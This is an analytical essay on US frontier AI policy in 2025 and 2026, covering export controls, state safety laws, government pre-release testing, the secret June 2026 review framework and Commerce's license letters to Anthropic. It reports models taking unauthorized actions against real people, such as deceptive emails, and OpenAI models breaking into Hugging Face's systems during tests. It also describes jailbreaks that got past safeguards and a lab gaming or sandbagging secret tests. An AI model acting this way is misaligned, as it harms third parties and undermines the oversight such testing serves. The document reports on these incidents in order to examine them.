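Kestrel, the model that Larkfield wanted to publish, would need no license. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Larkfield could therefore publish Heron's weights for the whole world, even though it needed permission to send them privately to one Indian company. As a result, the rule protected only models that their owners already wanted to keep secret.

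The control on weights was the closest the Biden administration came to licensing frontier models. It fell well short of the licensing plans in Congress, because Larkfield could train Heron, release it at home and sell access to it over the internet without anyone's permission.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The diplomatic complaint had some merit, since the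 second tier included EU members such as Poland and Portugal. But the announcement gave no separate reason for dropping the control on model weights.

Critics objected that the administration had nothing ready to replace the rule. An article in the National Law Review argued that the rule still worked and that, without it, no export control would restrict renting out computing power. The rule had warned American cloud companies to check whether foreign customers training very large models would need an export license.

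### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The administration could ignore the Diffusion Rule immediately, but repealing it took another eighteen months. The May 2025 announcement was unclear about what Commerce had done, because the web version described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF described it as "initiated".

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to review Commerce's policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, because Commerce had suspended the requirements for everyone and was acting as though the rule no longer existed. GAO therefore found that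 the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

The decision did not require Commerce to enforce anything, but it left exporters in an awkward position. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation and a later administration might take a different view.

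The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to repeal the Diffusion Rule early in 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". The control on model weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the administration used a different export control power against two Anthropic models.

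The November rule removed that control but kept parts of the old system, including an exception for chip manufacturing. It also covers rented computing power by requiring exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Eighteen months earlier, the administration had criticized Biden for sorting friendly countries into tiers.

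### The case for changing course

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the new policy on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said he suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

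Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted governments to treat the risks with more urgency. Vance's warning fits some of Biden's policies better than others. The Diffusion Rule could have cost American chip companies substantial foreign sales, and a licensing law might have delayed products. The reporting duty was very unlikely to kill an industry because its compliance costs were small.

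The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and most of its recommendations concern faster construction, fewer rules and exports to allies. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

But the plan kept much of the earlier concern about frontier models. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and would examine Chinese models for security flaws and foreign influence. The plan also recommended research on how models work internally and how to control them, and recommended that federally funded laboratories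 buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

The plan thus kept voluntary testing but left out mandatory reporting. Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on testing but argued that the government should still require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. This objection was reasonable, because companies with problems to hide are less likely to invite a testing center to examine their models.

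### The fight over state law

States began to regulate AI themselves, and the administration's allies in Congress tried to stop them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that fifty sets of rules would burden startups and help China. Senators reworked the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so it could pass with a simple majority under the Senate's budget procedure.

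Many Republicans opposed the plan. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. The plan's main weakness was that it had no federal standard to replace the state laws it would suspend. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed that autumn.

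Trump then tried to curb state AI laws through an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state requirements.

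An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or get Congress to pass a new statute. The order called for draft legislation, and the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. The framework asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI, and especially to bar states from regulating how developers build models. States would keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect children. The framework also advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator, so it did not support replacing state rules with federal licensing.

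### What California and New York carried over

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, borrows from both the 2023 pledges and Biden's order. It uses the order's compute threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, much as the companies pledged in 2023. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

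The law adds some things that the federal measures lacked. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework or misleads the public about it. If Larkfield's framework promises outside testing and Larkfield releases Heron without any, California can seek a penalty without showing that the promise was likely to mislead customers, which the FTC would have to show.

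New York's RAISE Act originally went further than the California law, but Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December 2025, obtained changes that brought it close to California's. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

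Because every leading American lab does business in California, these laws work much like national rules. Supporters of preemption object that two states should not set policy for the other 48, which is a fair point about democratic control. Their complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier models, since New York deliberately followed California.

The state laws do not fully replace the federal reports. Unlike the California law, Biden's order covered planned training runs and the location of large computing clusters. State officials also lack the classified information that would help them judge, for example, whether a model's hacking ability exceeds what foreign governments already have.

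### Whether executive action was the weakness

Many people attribute the collapse of Biden's policy to his reliance on executive action, which his successor could revoke with a signature. This explains why the policy was revoked so quickly, but it is less convincing as an account of what Biden should have done instead.

A press release ended the practical effect of the Diffusion Rule, even though the rule was legally in force and rested on a strong statute. A finished reporting rule would have been harder to repeal, but it would probably have ended the same way. BIS would also have had to finish it by about August 2024 to keep the next Congress from overturning it through the fast-track procedure, which would have barred BIS from issuing a similar rule later. The full reviews and comment periods would have taken all but a few weeks of the time between Biden's signature and that deadline,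 and BIS did not publish its proposal until September 2024.

Even a statute depends on a president willing to enforce it. In April 2024, large majorities in both parties passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and he extended the delay for the rest of the year. A reporting statute would still have been useful, because it would have remained law for a later president to enforce, and companies that ignored it would have risked penalties.

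The larger difficulty was passing such a statute. Republicans controlled the House, which had gone three weeks without a speaker and elected one only five days before Biden signed the order. Democrats held 51 Senate seats, and most bills needed 60 votes. The AI bill with the best prospects would have established AISI in law. Committees in both chambers approved versions of it in 2024, but neither reached a floor vote. The bill would have protected the testing center, which survived without it, but not the reporting duty.

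Without an executive order in October 2023, there would probably have been no reporting duty at all. A fairer criticism is that the administration took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule and never sent Congress a short bill that required only reports. Such a bill might well have failed, but it would have cost companies far less than licensing, and the leading labs' comments to BIS suggest that they would have accepted it.

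## Government testing of models before release

Voluntary testing was the main part of Biden's frontier AI policy that Trump kept. AISI tested two American models before their release in late 2024, and its successor, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These testers have always depended on companies to give them unreleased models, and they cannot stop a release. In June 2026 Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified threshold.

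### An institute that had to ask

Vice President Harris announced AISI in London on November 1, 2023, as Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, which had long experience in measurement but almost no power over companies. If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, had refused to show AISI its Heron model, the institute could not have forced it to. Biden's reporting duty didn't help much, because it required companies to answer questions from BIS but not to give AISI their models. The institute was also small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, while Britain had started its own institute with £100 million.

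AISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the agreements gave AISI access to major new models and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The companies had some reason to sign, since government testers could draw on classified knowledge and both companies had already promised outside testing in 2023.

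Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 gave AISI a larger role, making it the government's main contact for voluntary testing and requiring it to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to carry out malicious acts on its own. The NSA would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum applied only to federal agencies, so AISI still needed each company's consent.

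### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first model AISI tested under the agreements was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. AISI worked on both with the UK AI Safety Institute. The two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so calling the testing "joint" slightly overstates the collaboration.

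The tests covered biology, hacking, software development, and AI development. For hacking, the testers gave the model practice challenges and let it run commands and react to the results. For AI development, the American testers asked it to improve small machine-learning programs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best that people had achieved. They also tested models already on the market, because a new model adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

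NIST published the main results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

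Most of these differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. But o1 solved 18, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography problems that none of them had. That suggests a real but narrow improvement, and o1 did worse than the best comparison model on the British hacking tests.

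In biology, the American testers asked Sonnet multiple-choice questions about laboratory research and found that giving it access to specialized software improved some of its scores. Such questions can test whether a model knows useful facts, but not whether a novice could use it to make anything. The British institute did not publish its biology results for Sonnet. Both institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards and got past the versions they tried in most cases, as researchers had with other companies' models.

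The US AISI and UK AISI (2024) technical reports on Sonnet and o1 present their findings as preliminary. The testers had limited time, and a longer test might have found more. They did not judge whether either model was safe enough to release.

It is unclear what the companies did with the results. Anthropic received the findings before it released Sonnet. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in o1's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, but left out the results. Neither company announced a delay or a change to its model because of the tests. The two exercises showed that government scientists could test a frontier model before release and publish what they found, but there is no public evidence that the tests made either model safer.

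### From AISI to CAISI

The institute nearly lost much of its staff in early 2025. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and the administration did not take it to that month's AI summit in Paris. It narrowly escaped major cuts by Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). (Officials eventually chose a different name.)

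Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the new mandate kept most of the testing work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Those examples don't include loss of human control, although Biden's memorandum had included a similar risk.

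The center's two new tasks were to examine foreign AI systems, including for hidden malicious behavior, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The second task is in tension with testing, since the center has to report faults in the same American technology it promotes abroad. Lutnick promised no additional staff or money for the wider mandate.

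CAISI's testing has led to at least one clear product change. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. Voluntary testing works best in cases like this, where the company wants the flaws fixed as much as the government does. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if testers found a danger that OpenAI could remove only by delaying a profitable model.

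**Chinese models.** Much of the center's published work concerns Chinese developers. It has no testing agreements with them, but it doesn't need one to test a model that anyone can download. Its first such report, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST also lists later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That puts it roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

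Tests had become much more realistic by the time CAISI and the British institute examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. One test simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

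The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability, not everyday risk. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

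The report came out on July 23, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. It could warn defenders but not affect the release. A testing agreement gives officials more time with American models, but only those from companies that sign.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new mandate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements allow tests in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies take part through a task force first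 set up under Biden. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation*, the company's agreement covers tests of its safeguards as well as its models.

The center has published detailed results for only a small share of these evaluations, mostly of Chinese models. Confidentiality probably makes American companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies fixed the problems.

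Testing models without safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. The institute has since begun to build tighter network controls. The American center has published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

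By late October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Apart from that term, the mandate on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as in 2025. The center's newer work includes a chemistry test that its partner Scale AI developed to help agencies judge a model's risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as the first from that partnership. The center is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft methods for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

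### How the June 2026 order works

The Trump administration turned to a more formal system after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials who had dismissed safety rules, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). One person told Axios that officials had been working on a security framework before Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Under that plan, the Pentagon would have led safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local government.

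Some officials also discussed an "FDA for AI", which would have approved models before release. A draft order from May was less strict but would have given the government 90 days with a model. The White House pulled the draft on May 21. Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026) mentions reports of lobbying calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, which the White House had not confirmed.

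Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, with a limit of 30 days. For Larkfield and Heron, the process in section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, would work like this:

1. While Heron is still in development, Larkfield can ask the government whether it qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA director decides, using a classified set of tests of hacking ability. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.
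3. If Heron qualifies, Larkfield can give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "other trusted partners". The government has to protect Larkfield's secrets and guard against insiders who might misuse the model.
4. Larkfield and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, which get Heron early so that they can use it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

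Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If those partners receive Heron on March 31, the government's access begins on March 1 at the earliest, even if Larkfield doesn't sell Heron to the public until May. The order sets no minimum period for either stage.

Early access for defenders is the most useful part of this design. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is as helpful to the hospital as to an attacker, and whoever has it first gains an advantage. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A month may still be too short for a small hospital, which often must wait for its software supplier to write a fix and then find a safe time to install it.

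The order also moved influence away from the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, and Commerce has only an advisory role through NIST. The order does not name CAISI. A good reason for the shift is that the NSA knows more about real cyberattacks than NIST does. But CAISI was built to work with companies and publish its methods, and an intelligence agency has much less practice at either.

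Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the clause blocked an "FDA for AI" while the rest of the section created the government test such a regulator would need to determine when a model has become dangerous. This is partly right, but the test measures only hacking ability.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

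The order gave officials 60 days to finish the classified tests and the voluntary framework, and the White House said on August 3 that it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the final version with these companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory.

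The White House has not published the framework, and most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that, by their account, a covered model has closed weights, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria, and one person later summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

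This definition does not quite match the order, which refers only to hacking ability and makes no exception for open models. The framework reportedly excludes open models and provides that nothing in it should restrict them after release. A practical reason for the exclusion is that giving trusted partners early access protects little if everyone can download the model a month later. But the exclusion leaves a large gap, and Nolan points out that it also covers the open Chinese models that most worry Washington, although no voluntary American framework could do much about those.

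During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan thinks this means the company's own staff, which would make the framework one of the few policies to affect how a lab uses a model internally before release. The phrase could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders while officials have a model. If it does mean company staff, labs would lose a good deal by giving up their newest models for a month, because they now use them to write much of their own code.

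Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Test results are more reliable that way, because an early version may behave differently from the finished one. But this timing can also delay sales by up to 30 days, because the company already has a product ready to sell. Testing early versions would cause less delay, but outside experts might never see the final model, a problem critics noticed in the 2023 pledges.

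| | AISI agreements, 2024 | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Framework, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No public list |
| Who leads | AISI | CAISI, with other agencies | The NSA director decides what is covered; officials from several agencies review |
| Main risks | Hacking, biology, AI development | Hacking, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Hacking in the order; "national security risks" in the framework |
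| Length of access | Not announced | Not announced | Up to 30 days |
| What the public can see | Reports on two American models | Reports on Chinese models, and little about American ones | The order but not the framework |

The framework seems to have formalized an existing practice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. OpenAI had worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). How free the companies were to refuse is disputed.

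### Whether the rules should be secret

The White House has offered little public justification for keeping the framework private. An official told Axios that the government does not have to "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also notes that the order did not require publication.

The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is better. If Larkfield knew the exact challenges, it could train Heron to do well on them, or to do badly and escape the process. The challenges might also reveal which attacks the NSA considers possible and which weaknesses it knows about. A lab may also share more about an unreleased model if it trusts that competitors will never read the results.

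None of this is a reason to keep the procedure secret, since knowing how to apply for a test, who may see its model, or how to challenge a decision would not help Larkfield cheat. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* accepts that some technical details may need protection but calls for the government to publish its criteria, covering which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a danger must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The essay argues that published criteria matter even more in a voluntary system than in a compulsory one, because companies have to decide whether to join.

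Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only tech companies have seen "doesn't work". Free-market critics also objected to the secrecy, but for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed Biden's reporting requirement, expected the new system to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run the process in public view.

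Smaller companies have the most concrete complaint. A lab that wasn't at the briefing cannot tell whether its next model will qualify or whether taking part is worthwhile. Developers of open models told Nolan that exclusion might hurt them too, because customers could come to prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Exclusion could also help, since a company outside the framework can release its models without waiting. Which effect is larger will depend on whether buyers treat a government review as a mark of quality, and there is no evidence yet either way.

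The choice of trusted partners raises similar problems, because a bank or security company with early access gains an advantage over its competitors. By September, the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that the framework could hide corruption or political manipulation of models, along with criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. No public evidence supports the charge of corruption, but officials cannot easily show that they apply the selection rules fairly if they refuse to publish them.

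The framework could also affect allies. The British institute has tested American models since 2024, but nobody outside the process knows whether the framework allows foreign governments to be trusted partners. Conner (2026) listed this as an unresolved issue in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13, when the framework was still unpublished. If it did bar sharing with foreign governments, the American testers would lose their most experienced partner.

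The final framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026). It lacks one even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing that summer. A White House official replied that work with industry to carry out the framework was continuing.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu has proposed a compromise that would keep the tests classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She would have federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and would have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Those centers already have secure facilities and take no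 money from the labs, though an additional review could use up much of a 30-day window. Because they depend on the Defense Department and other agencies for contracts, they could more easily resist pressure from Larkfield than from the government.

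## Export licenses on AI models in 2026 and the dispute over de facto licensing

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new model at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right called the result de facto licensing, a phrase that fits the Anthropic case well but the OpenAI case only in part.

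### The June letters

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

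At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses such letters to tell a company that it needs an export license for a named item. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that, until further notice, Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any destination in the world or to any foreign person anywhere. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the letter also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

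Formally, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and location couldn't show who was allowed access, since a French citizen in Chicago was barred and an American's eligibility in Paris was doubtful at best. The company therefore cut off access for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

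Talks with officials began almost immediately. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Trump refused a request from Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, for an exemption.

On June 26, Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to listed entities, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's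 Mythos*.

A third letter, dated June 30, withdrew the requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### Why the government acted

The June 12 letter cited legal provisions but did not explain the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and officials imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials also worried that Anthropic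 had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers, who could have used those models instead.

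Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it published a specific comparison, while Commerce gave only a general public explanation. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Commerce, because Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks.

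A jailbreak that exposes minor flaws might later expose serious ones, and officials had only a few days to judge it, so a temporary precaution was defensible. It is harder to justify a worldwide ban that also cut off the defenders in Anthropic's own program. R Street Institute, which opposes most AI regulation, argued that every model has weaknesses that need patching, and asked whether officials could now switch off a lab's product whenever someone reported a weakness.

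As a result of the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

Some observers suspected that the export controls were retaliation against Anthropic. The company had been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since February, when the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. In mid-June, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Later that month, however, a request to OpenAI held back that company's model for similar reasons, which weakens the retaliation theory. Still, OpenAI received only a request,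 before its launch, while Anthropic was given an order after its model was already out.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is Commerce's main authority over "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Lutnick's letter relied on section 4817 of the statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a BIS regulation, section 744.22, which lets the bureau require a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

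BIS sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters take effect without public comment and often come before a published rule. The Anthropic letter was much broader, since it covered the whole world and named no suspect customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

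The letter could stop ordinary use of Fable 5 only if export law controlled the model and letting a person use it counted as exporting it.

The first condition is plausibly met. Export rules cover "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and weights fit that definition better than any other part of a model. But the letter named the models themselves and did not identify any other item they were required for. Commerce also did not rely on the unenforced January 2025 control on weights.

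The second condition is much more doubtful. Exporting usually means sending something abroad, but under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, lets a Canadian engineer in California copy the weights of its Heron model, it has probably exported them to Canada. When a customer in Toronto asks Heron a question, the customer receives text, and the weights stay on Larkfield's servers.

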